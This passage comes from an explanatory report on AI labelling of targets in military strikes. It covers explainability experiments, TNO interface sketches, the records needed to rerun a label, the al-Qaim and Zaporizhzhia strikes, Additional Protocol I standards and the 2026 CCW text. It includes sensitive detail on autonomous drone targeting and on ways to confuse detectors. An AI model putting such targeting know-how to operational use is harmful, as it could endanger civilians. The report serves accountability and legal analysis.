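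Showing people how much each feature contributed did not make them more careful, even though the agents used simple formulas with a handful of features, whose contributions were much easier to understand than those of a deep network would be. A reminder of what was at stake did change their behaviour. For the figure with the hoe, the reminder might read, "If this label is wrong, a strike could kill a farmer. If you ignore it and it is right, troops may come under fire." An operator could become more cautious after reading this without learning anything about how the software chose the label.

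More overrides do not necessarily mean better decisions. With the agent that made more decisions itself, participants who saw the consequences took back more of the most sensitive decisions, as the researchers wanted. But they had based the point at which a human should decide on a survey of how comfortable people felt, not on known mistakes. The explanations also had no measurable effect on the number of victims rescued, though most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement.

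In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers and confidence improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

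The two studies differ on whether explanations make people more willing to go along with an AI, but neither found that explaining a decision's features made people better at catching mistakes. The case for explanations is strongest when the operator can check them against something else, as when someone who sees "Cool ground +0.175" knows that the ground is irrelevant. If the operator can't tell what a thin line is, a bright patch over it doesn't help much and may make the label more persuasive.

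### When the screen leaves one choice

An interface can also limit how the operator can respond to a label. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online, who watched ten videos from a civilian delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty and the screen displayed six actions. Depending on the participant's group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

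The AI always left the correct action available, except in the last video, in which every action led to a crash. The experiment therefore measured how people felt after a failure but didn't test whether they could spot faulty advice. Participants with one available action were the most accurate in the earlier videos and decided fastest, but felt less responsible for the crash. Leaving two, four or six actions made no significant difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt.

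Participants with only one available action rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions. Accepting it was reasonable, since the action was nearly always right and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone. But a military screen that offers only "confirm armed" or "reject" could create the same habit of accepting with a less reliable system. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and argue that holding the operator morally responsible would be unreasonable if the AI left only one suitable and one unsuitable action.

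### TNO's sketches for a reconnaissance drone

Steen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, sketched screens intended to give soldiers more to consider than a label. The sketches are set in their fictional peace mission, in which one soldier operates the drone and a team leader makes the decisions. They show what a team leader could question and what the system could record, but they are only possible designs, and the paper reports no tests of them.

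The first screen shows an object that the drone could not classify. A small green bar represents benefits to local civilians, and a large red bar represents risks to the mission's own troops. Buttons change how far the assessment extends in distance and time, from less than a kilometre and an hour to 100 kilometres and 48 hours. If the red bar almost disappeared at the smallest setting, the team leader could ask whether the danger was immediate or depended on a guess about the next two days.

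The bars could still hide a judgement about whose safety matters more. In a separate example about the drone's altitude, Steen and colleagues give troops' safety a weight of 5 and the population's sentiments a weight of 3. An option that is one point better for the population and one point worse for the troops then scores −2, but it would score +2 if the weights were swapped. A team leader could challenge the choice of weights only if the screen displayed them.

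Another screen displays a reminder of the duty to protect civilians and a suggestion to consult a commander. In Uruzgan, such a reminder might have prompted someone to ask what evidence showed that the passengers were civilians. The consultation leaves a record that could help people reconstruct the decision later, but the record would not include the detector's score, threshold or version unless the designers added them.

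A third sketch adds information about people and places from outside databases. For a hospital, it could show the manager's name and picture, and note that the building is also used to distribute food and water. This would help the team leader understand whom an attack would harm. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be wrong and that fighters may pose as civilians, so the operator would need to see where each entry came from and how old it was.

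### Explaining one label or the general criteria

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it). Explaining one label also differs from stating the criteria a system applies to everyone. Saliency maps, feature contributions and the reasons a language model writes all explain one label. So do most of ISOLATE's stored explanations, which cover individual probes. Its published sample of rules is closer to a statement of general criteria.

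The firefighting experiment shows how much explanations of single decisions can leave out. For the decision to send in firefighters to rescue a badly injured victim, both agents estimated moral sensitivity with this formula:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. M is 3.99 when 40 minutes are left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is close to the fire.

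One agent left decisions to the participant when M was above 3.5, and the other did so only when M was above 5.0. At an M of 3.99, the first would have let the participant decide and the second would have decided by itself. The feature contributions would have been identical, because both agents used the same formula.

Across the whole task, one agent left 71% of decisions to the participants and the other only 19%. All 72 participants worked with both agents, but only 38 noticed the difference. Telling them the two thresholds plainly would have made it clear immediately.

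The same would happen with the label "armed". Two detectors, one with a threshold of 0.60 and the other with 0.40, could produce the same score and saliency map for the farmer with the hoe. An operator could study every explanation on the screen without learning how many more people the lower threshold had labelled "armed".

A useful statement of general criteria would therefore include the threshold and who set it, the categories and where their training labels came from, and the error rates measured on different types of terrain. For a detector trained without examples of hoes, it would also include the fact that the developers had not tested the detector on people carrying farm tools. The operator could read the statement before the flight, when there is time to think.

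## Two strikes reviewed afterwards: Iraq 2024 and Zaporizhzhia 2026

A reviewer has more time than an operator to question a label, but depends on the records that survive. A US airstrike killed a student in Iraq in February 2024. The US held the records, and outsiders could only ask questions. When a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators could not see Russia's files but could take apart the drones.

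### What it takes to rerun a label

Rerunning a label means giving the same software the same input and checking whether it produces the same result. To do this, and to find out whether the label mattered, a reviewer needs six records:

- The sensor data, meaning the original frames or sound. A recording of the operator's screen is a poor substitute, because compression and overlaid boxes change the pixels.
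- The model version, including the network's weights and the code that prepares each image.
- The threshold in force at the time.
- The score the software gave at the time. If the rerun gives a clearly different score, the reviewer probably has the wrong frame or the wrong version.
- The screen display, since the operator may have seen the label without the score, or next to a picture too small to check.
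- The human action: who accepted, changed or ignored the label, when, and under what instructions.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. An uncompressed heat image of 640 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, is about 0.66 megabytes, and the other entries add very little. A system that assigned 1,000 labels an hour and saved one image for each would need about 0.66 gigabytes an hour. The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, carries more than 100 gigabytes of visual information on its drive, according to United24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*. One hundred gigabytes would hold about 150 hours of such records. Satellite images are much larger, but a system could save just the part around each label.

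### The student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack in Jordan that had killed three American troops. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died outside his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border.

Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, told Bloomberg that Project Maven had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

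The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. Its software searches satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets and tracks movement. The results usually go into the Maven Smart System, a decision support system made by the American company Palantir. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), this larger system also brings together data from drones and intelligence reports.

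US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30% in desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The figure seems relevant to western Iraq, but it could mean that over 70% of the software's detections were false or that it missed over 70% of the objects it was looking for. Frequent false detections would endanger people nearby, while frequent misses would mostly make the software less useful. The figure also may not apply to Al-Qaim, which is a town rather than open desert.

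In March 2026, two years after the strike, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* presented the results of a joint investigation with The Independent. It combined two official statements. Moore had said that AI helped find the targets that night, and the US military had accepted that it killed al-Rawi by mistake. If both applied to the same strike, he would be the first civilian a military had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. But Moore had spoken about the strikes as a group, and she may have meant that Maven helped with every target or only with some.

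In response to the investigation, a Central Command spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal inquiry had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible if the internal investigation never looked for AI. As with the heat check in Shawal, finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found something had it been there. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that their main purpose is to establish whether civilians were harmed, and that none covered the technology used to choose the target. If the al-Qaim file was similar, "no indication" is very weak evidence that AI played no part.

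Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, said in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military could not be keeping a record of its targeting assessments, or it would be able to trace where the intelligence came from. That is the natural reading of "no way of knowing", since the spokesperson could have declined to comment instead, as happened with a question about compensation. But the records might exist somewhere the spokesperson could not search, or Central Command might not have known exactly which targets Moore meant.

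Later accounts left out this uncertainty. Prospect, a British magazine, wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting in the strike, although Airwars had put a question mark in its own headline.

### What "no errors" covered

Central Command also told The Independent that "no errors were found" in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, the military's pre-strike forecast of civilian harm. As in Shawal, this means the staff followed the procedure, which may still have been unable to detect the person who died.

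His brother Anmar has given two different accounts of how he died. Soon after the strike, according to Tawfeeq in *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed*, Anmar told CNN that the family believed a secondary explosion had killed his brother. Strikes had hit three houses where an Iranian-backed militia stored weapons, and rockets stored there kept going off for hours. In 2026 Anmar told the investigation that the strike hit a car parked a few metres from his brother.

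If a missile hit the car, a reviewer has to find out who or what labelled the car a target. If the weapons store exploded, the store may have been correctly labelled a target, and the mistake may have been in predicting how far the effects would reach. Maven could have helped find either target without contributing to the failure to protect al-Rawi. There is no public evidence that software or an analyst ever labelled him.

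The Independent reports that he stepped outside after hearing noise overhead and died within seconds, so even a perfect count of people in the street a minute earlier would have missed him. A live alert about people entering the street would have helped only if a sensor was watching it and the crew could still hold back or divert the weapon.

Neither Airwars nor The Independent names the aircraft that struck al-Qaim or the sensor that supplied the pictures. The strike may have involved drone video, satellite images, both or neither. It therefore illustrates the problem of missing records of AI in targeting, but it is not evidence of how well software labels people in drone footage.

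The official record of the casualties also changed. In late 2024 the military judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. A Defense Department report in July 2025 confirmed one dead, an adult man. A two-line letter to al-Rawi's family, dated January 2025, offered condolences but did not explain the strike. The strikes also reportedly killed three to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, a group of mostly Shia militias partly integrated into the Iraqi state. Medical workers are protected too, but the published account of the US findings doesn't mention them.

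Interviews can sometimes replace missing records, as they did for the Uruzgan pilot's unwritten threshold. They would be much less useful at the speed Maven has since reached, because no analyst is likely to remember a particular targeting recommendation two years later. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 recommendations an hour.

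Whitworth also said that his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If it stays attached as a product moves through the targeting process, reviewers could use it to tell whether AI contributed to a target, which Central Command couldn't do. That would help in reviewing later operations, including the Iran campaign in which the Minab school strike took place. But rerunning the classification also requires the image, version and score. Without those, outsiders can only guess at the criteria. Dorsey, for example, told The Independent that "maybe" somebody had programmed in carrying a weapon as one.

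### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, later died of their wounds, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

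The New York Times investigated the strike and reported in August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed the drone had selected its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that an operator normally flies by radio. The examined drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. The investigators found stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to recognize and attack.

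The best-supported claim is that no human steered the drone at the end. An explosion might destroy an antenna, but some of the other drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and they had no antennas either. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from any drone in the group.

A drone can also avoid radio by trailing an optical fibre back to its operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia was already testing a Molniya of this type (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, 2026). But the long fibre would probably leave traces, and the published accounts of the wreckage mention none.

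It is harder to show that the software selected the target. A drone without an operator could instead navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, then dive at a point that somebody had marked beforehand. That requires a camera and a computer but no antenna, and the software doesn't choose a target during the flight. The Jetson can run either kind of program, so its presence doesn't show which one the drone used.

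The word "AI" doesn't show whether a drone chose its own target either. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research organisation, has described equipment on the Molniya as a video tracker "marketed as artificial intelligence". A simple tracker follows an object that somebody has picked out for it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, that works in a similar way. The pilot selects a target, the drone locks on, and its computer flies the last 500 metres. But the pilot must be connected to the drone to select a target, and the Molniyas without antennas apparently never had a connection.

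The best evidence that the software could choose is therefore the recovered code. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that the missing antennas had already led air defence commanders to suspect autonomy, so the investigators had good reason to examine the code. But they haven't published it, so outsiders have to trust their reading. They work for a country at war with Russia and have an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons.

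Some of the evidence does not depend on their word. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that these were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators could read modules from the attack and from intact test drones. Several drones took part in the attack, so it is unclear whether the module from the fatal drone was still readable.

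This is still far better evidence than there was for earlier claims. *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, examined reports about another Russian drone, the KUB-BLA. Those reports relied mainly on two press releases, and the one about AI did not mention the drone. The evidence for the V2U is more like that for the Molniya. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites the V2U's missing communication parts, its suitable onboard computer, and how the drones behaved in use.

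### Why propane tanks

Investigators think that operators sent the drone to the gas station and that its software then aimed at the propane tanks there. People plausibly chose the station. PBS's *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time* reports that Russian forces had increasingly attacked Ukrainian gas stations. Beskrestnov says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that they had already used V2U drones for such attacks in Kharkiv in May.

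The inference about the tanks is the weakest of the three. It depends on the categories in the code and on the direction of the drone's approach, because the drone hit the building before it reached anything at the station. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the software had learned to recognize propane tanks, while Censor.NET mentions gas stations among the categories. Both may be right, but if "gas station" was a category, the software could have aimed at the station as a whole.

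The flight path could not easily be used to distinguish between the possibilities. If a fuel truck stood 5 metres to one side of the tanks and the drone was 100 metres away, the directions to the two would differ by only about 3 degrees. A drone turning to avoid a building may be off by more than that.

The software didn't need to label anyone a civilian, whatever it aimed at. A detector trained only on tanks, trucks and buildings treats people as part of the background, however clearly the camera shows them. If a detector also has a "person" category, the software could use it to attack people or to call off an attack when they are close. The published accounts don't list all the detector's categories, so it is unknown whether "person" was one of them. The people at the apartment building died because the drone failed to fly around it. Labelling them would have prevented this only if the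 software had been designed to turn away from people.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The claim is limited to civilian deaths and Russian drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that its autonomous quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. People chose the area in both operations, and in Zaporizhzhia they also appear to have chosen the site.

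There is no known official Russian reply to the findings about the strike. On 1 July, five days before the strike, the Russian news report *Без связи и контроля извне* (Life.ru, 2026) repeated Beskrestnov's first warning about a Molniya without an antenna and presented the technology as progress. Beskrestnov had been more careful at that stage. TSN's *Росія почала застосовувати нові автономні дрони* reports that he said the design might point to a gradual move towards full autonomy. In late August, the Kremlin's spokesman repeated, without discussing Zaporizhzhia, that Russia attacks only "military and near-military infrastructure", according to *Kremlin announces continued strikes on Kyiv and a pause in negotiations*.

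### What a recovered computer can reveal

A drone without a radio link has to carry its whole classifier. Investigators who recover a readable computer may therefore obtain the program, the list of categories, the threshold and the model's weights. Beskrestnov told NV (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026) that these drones usually use YOLOv5, a publicly available network of the family described earlier. Knowing the family helps investigators load the weights correctly, but the weights determine what the recovered version recognizes.

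With the detector's weights, they could run it on thousands of pictures of tanks, trucks, buses and people, and measure how often it confuses them. They could also change one thing at a time, as Zhang and Su did with backgrounds. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. A working copy of the model would show whether this lowers the score for "tank", at least in photographs.

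These tests would reveal much about the general criteria, but not what happened on 6 July. For that, investigators need the frames the camera recorded in the last seconds, which are lost unless the computer saved them and the drive survived. With those frames, one rerun would normally be enough, because a detector of this kind, unlike a language model, gives practically the same result for the same input each time.

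Without the frames, investigators could photograph the station from along the probable flight path. If, for example, the model scored the tanks above its threshold in 14 of 20 such pictures, this would show that the software could have selected them. But the drone may have seen the tanks from one of the other six angles, or a tree may have blocked its view. The original score would also be missing, so investigators couldn't check the reconstruction against it.

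The route stored on the computer can show where people sent the drone, but not why, what they knew about the people nearby, or who approved the attack. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025), a Ukrainian human rights report, explains that proving intent in ordinary drone attacks requires knowing how a drone behaves under an operator's control and after losing the signal. The report treats this behavior as additional data, not sufficient proof. A drone that never had a signal doesn't provide this data, so evidence of intent would have to come from the choice of site, the category list and the orders.

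Investigators may be unable to recover a drone's computer. Euromaidan Press reports that the Molniya Ukraine shot down around the time of the strike had a separate detonation circuit that opening the top cover would trigger. The modules investigators recovered were unencrypted, which made them much easier to read. If a later version is encrypted, investigators could recover the computer intact and still be unable to read the model.

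### The two strikes against the list

The table shows which of the six records are public for each strike.

| Record | Al-Qaim, February 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | No public information, including on which sensor or aircraft was involved | Investigators report stored terrain images, but there is no public camera footage from the drone |
| Model version | Moore named Project Maven, but no version is public | Investigators report reading the code; the exact version and weights are not public |
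| Threshold | No public information | Possibly in the recovered code, but not public |
| Score | No public information | No public information |
| Screen display | No public information | Probably none during the final approach, since no operator was connected |
| Human action | Analysts vetted the target and estimated the harm to civilians, but the details are not public | Operators sent the drone to the gas station, according to Ukrainian investigators; their orders are not public |

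Nobody outside the two governments can rerun the classification from either strike, and for al-Qaim it isn't certain that there was one. Investigators who had wreckage from the Zaporizhzhia strike learned more about the attacker's software than the US review of al-Qaim revealed about Maven, because the drone had to carry its software to the target. Maven's software stayed on American computers, where any useful records would also be.

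Central Command could search those computers, or say whether logs from February 2024 still exist. Ukraine could publish the category list and test results without the missing footage, but it has its own reason for secrecy, because Russia could retrain the detector if Ukraine published what confuses it. When Beskrestnov warned on 3 July that Russia had begun using the new drones in large numbers, he said the military would look for countermeasures quietly, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

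## What the law of war requires of a civilian label

A reviewer with all six records would still need a standard for judging the label. The law of war provides one, although it regulates attacks rather than software. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Suppose a drone is watching a farm track at night, and the commander's screen displays "three people, 80% armed, no civilians". The commander has a missile and must decide whether the display justifies using it.

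More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The Protocol applies mainly to wars between states. Of the strikes examined so far, only the one in Zaporizhzhia was part of a war between two states that have joined it. The United States or Israel carried out the others.

Customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and regard as legally required, binds those countries too. It includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions, and the United States accepts both. States disagree more about what a commander must do when unsure whether the people on the screen are civilians.

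### Three people on a farm track

The basic rule, distinction, allows attacks only on military objectives, such as enemy fighters and their equipment. In a 2020 article in *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, Elliot Winter examines separately whether machines can handle the observation, recognition and judgement needed to apply it. On the commander's screen, "three people" is close to an observation, "armed" is a recognition, and "no civilians" is a judgement about legal status.

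Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Software that labels people "not a civilian" because they are armed reverses this presumption, for example when it labels a shepherd who carries a rifle. Unless somebody has evidence that the three people belong to an armed group or are taking a direct part in hostilities, the display should read "three people, status unknown".

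Article 50 doesn't state how much doubt is enough to require treating a person as a civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The Uruzgan pilot's "conservative call" was based on the same concern for troops, but even under the British reading, the commander has to assess the available information first.

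Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised manual instructs commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is an improvement, but "indicates" is no more precise than "doubt", and an officer could cite "80% armed" as the indication.

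Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilians. Weapons treaties define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If nobody is under fire and the drone can fly closer, a better look is feasible. The illustrative camera from the first section would have to come within about 690 metres to tell a weapon from a tool. If the three people are shooting at a patrol, there may be no time to fly closer, but the shooting is much better evidence than the label.

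The commander must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is a civilian, and must not attack if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A count of "three people" leaves out anyone under a roof, as in Shawal. A label of "no civilians" therefore can't replace an estimate of who else is there.

The law protects wounded and surrendering fighters if an attacker recognises them as such or should do so in the circumstances. Because it covers what an attacker should recognise, a commander can't escape the duty to spare them by using software that has no category for raised hands.

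### What the 80% leaves open

The display doesn't show what the 80% refers to, so the table gives four possible meanings. The first two rows assume that each person is equally likely to be armed, independently of the others.

| What "80% armed" might mean | Chance that all three people are armed |
|---|---|
| Each person has an 80% chance of being armed | 51% |
| There is an 80% chance that at least one of them is armed | 7% |
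| There is an 80% chance that all three are armed | 80% |
| The network's score was 0.8, and nobody has checked it against known outcomes | Unknown |

Even on the first reading, with a score that testers have checked, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three people is unarmed. Suppose also that a quarter of the armed people in the district are civilian herders and guards, and that everyone unarmed is a civilian. Each of the three then has a 60% chance of being a fighter. The chance that all three are fighters is 0.6³, or about 22%, so "no civilians" would be wrong nearly four times in five.

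Even if a detector always identified armed people correctly, the chance that all three were fighters would rise only to about 42%, because a quarter of armed people would be civilians.

No treaty sets a percentage at which doubt ends, and a fixed figure would fit badly with Article 57. A score can inform the decision to attack, but it doesn't reflect what the commander could still do to check. For example, the score might be 0.8 both before and after the drone flies closer. Before the drone does so, the commander has a feasible way to find out more, so attacking on the score alone would be very hard to justify.

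### Reviewing the software before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A drone that picks its own targets clearly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only puts labels on a commander's screen needs one. The purpose of the rule favours reviewing the program if its labels help determine who gets attacked. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn which terrain or objects the testers used.

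At talks in Geneva in 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol had effective review procedures, while some states that had joined it had none. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records his argument that reviews matter most for technologies whose capabilities people don't entirely understand.

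Software is hard to review once and for all because it changes after approval. The delegates discussed requiring a new review when a modification had a "substantial" or, as the UK preferred, a "material" effect on how a weapon identifies and selects targets. Lowering a threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 should meet either test. In the example with five people, it changed the output from "two armed" to "three armed" without altering the network.

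The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, doesn't fill this gap because it excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### May a commander trust a label nobody can explain?

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that existing law can govern autonomous weapons and doesn't forbid them as such. They define doubt as the degree of uncertainty that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Their article is about autonomous weapons in general, but the reasoning extends to opaque classifiers. If the law requires reasonable decisions, a commander may rely on a tool that has proved reliable in similar conditions, even if no one can explain its individual outputs.

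The best argument for this view is that requiring explanations could harm more civilians. Suppose one detector outputs explanations with its labels and wrongly marks 10% of civilians as fighters, while another outputs only labels and wrongly marks 2%. Among 1,000 civilians, the first would make 100 mistakes and the second 20, so banning the second would put 80 more people at risk. Human judgement isn't transparent either. The Israeli officer who had "a feeling" that the figures at Gaza's harbour were adults gave a reviewer very little to examine.

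Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers take a stricter view in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). They accept that the law of war doesn't directly regulate opaque AI, but argue that using a fully opaque system could break the law because people can't fulfil some of their central duties without being able to foresee or explain its behaviour. A commander has to verify the target on the screen, and an average from a test range doesn't verify that particular target. If an intercepted call also points to the three people, the commander needs to know whether the software had already used that call. Otherwise the commander may count the same evidence twice, as could happen with the pipe that produced both a line and a clank.

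Those who think reliability is enough can reply that commanders use radar without understanding its electronics, and can check a label against other evidence without understanding the network. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

That is a good reply to a demand for an explanation with every label, but it doesn't justify relying on the error rate alone. The 2% figure is useful only if the test conditions resembled those where the drone is flying. To judge that, a reasonable commander has to know a good deal about the classifier's general criteria and how it was tested, even if nobody can trace how the network produced a particular score. At Geneva, Australia's delegate proposed a similar standard, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

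Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a commander who honestly trusted a wrong label would usually lack the intent that the crime requires. The state is still responsible if its forces broke the law. After an attack, investigators would have to learn what the commander knew about the tool's limits to judge whether trusting the label was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher's standard therefore depends on records almost as much as Kwik and van Engers's does.

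### The text agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text, which an expert group negotiated over three years, is not binding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

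The text would not cover the commander's screen as described. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A system falls outside this description if a person decides to fire and the system cannot attack by itself. On the last day of the talks, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. According to a United Nations transcript, he also explained that a system still counts if people choose only a category of target and the machine finds the objects within it. The Molniya fits this description if the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right, but Maven does not, because it advises analysts.

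In den Bosch summarised the agreed text a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

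Understanding effects is a weaker requirement than understanding labels. A commander may know that a missile will kill everyone within 10 metres of a target without knowing why the software chose that target. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from July 2026, went further and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. None of these was in the December 2025 draft, so all four were added and removed within nine months.

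The table compares earlier wording with the outcome. The entries on removed wording come from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), except for the one on human review.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Needed for compliance with the law | Still needed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Required in July 2026 | No reference |
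| Ethical considerations | Due regard required in December 2025 | No reference |
| Design and development | Included alongside use in December 2025 | No reference |
| Body of law | International law, especially the law of war | The law of war only |
| Human review of targets identified by AI before an attack | Required, according to The Washington Post | Removed |

The Washington Post, as relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, attributes the removals to American and Russian diplomats, who spent nearly 15 hours on the text on the final day. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Neither government answered its questions. Austria's delegate later complained in open session about last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but did not name them.

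States had a legal reason to be cautious about the deleted terms. The UK's delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and other delegations asked what standard a weapon would have to meet. But states could have narrowed the requirements without deleting them. Australia and Singapore had suggested qualifying the terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the UK was willing to keep explainability. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair's revised draft of 3 September still contained the disputed terms, with added clarification.

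The most serious loss for reviewers is traceability, which the UK's delegate described as reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. That is much of what a reviewer needs to rerun a label. The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, but it did not require them to keep such records. On 3 September the chair reduced the paragraph on these mechanisms to its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. An army could have an investigation procedure and still be unable to determine whether AI was involved, as with al-Rawi.

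Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. It also rejected any reading that would require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, so even the surviving sentence on human judgement leaves each state wide discretion. The US rules may also change, since President Trump in June ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

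In November the member states set up a two-year process to develop an instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The traceability requirement could return during those talks.

The ICRC proposes a ban that would avoid the classification problem. It would cover autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering fighters. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. They could not attack the propane tanks at a gas station, or a bus carrying soldiers, because the bus might be back in civilian service by the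 time of the strike.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much clearer than a rule that requires a machine to recognise civilians, because it would rule out every person as a target. But a weapon could correctly identify a tank and kill a family beside it, so someone would still have to check who was nearby. The ban also wouldn't apply to a system that displays civilian labels to a commander, since a human decides whether to attack.

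### An emblem that a heat camera can read

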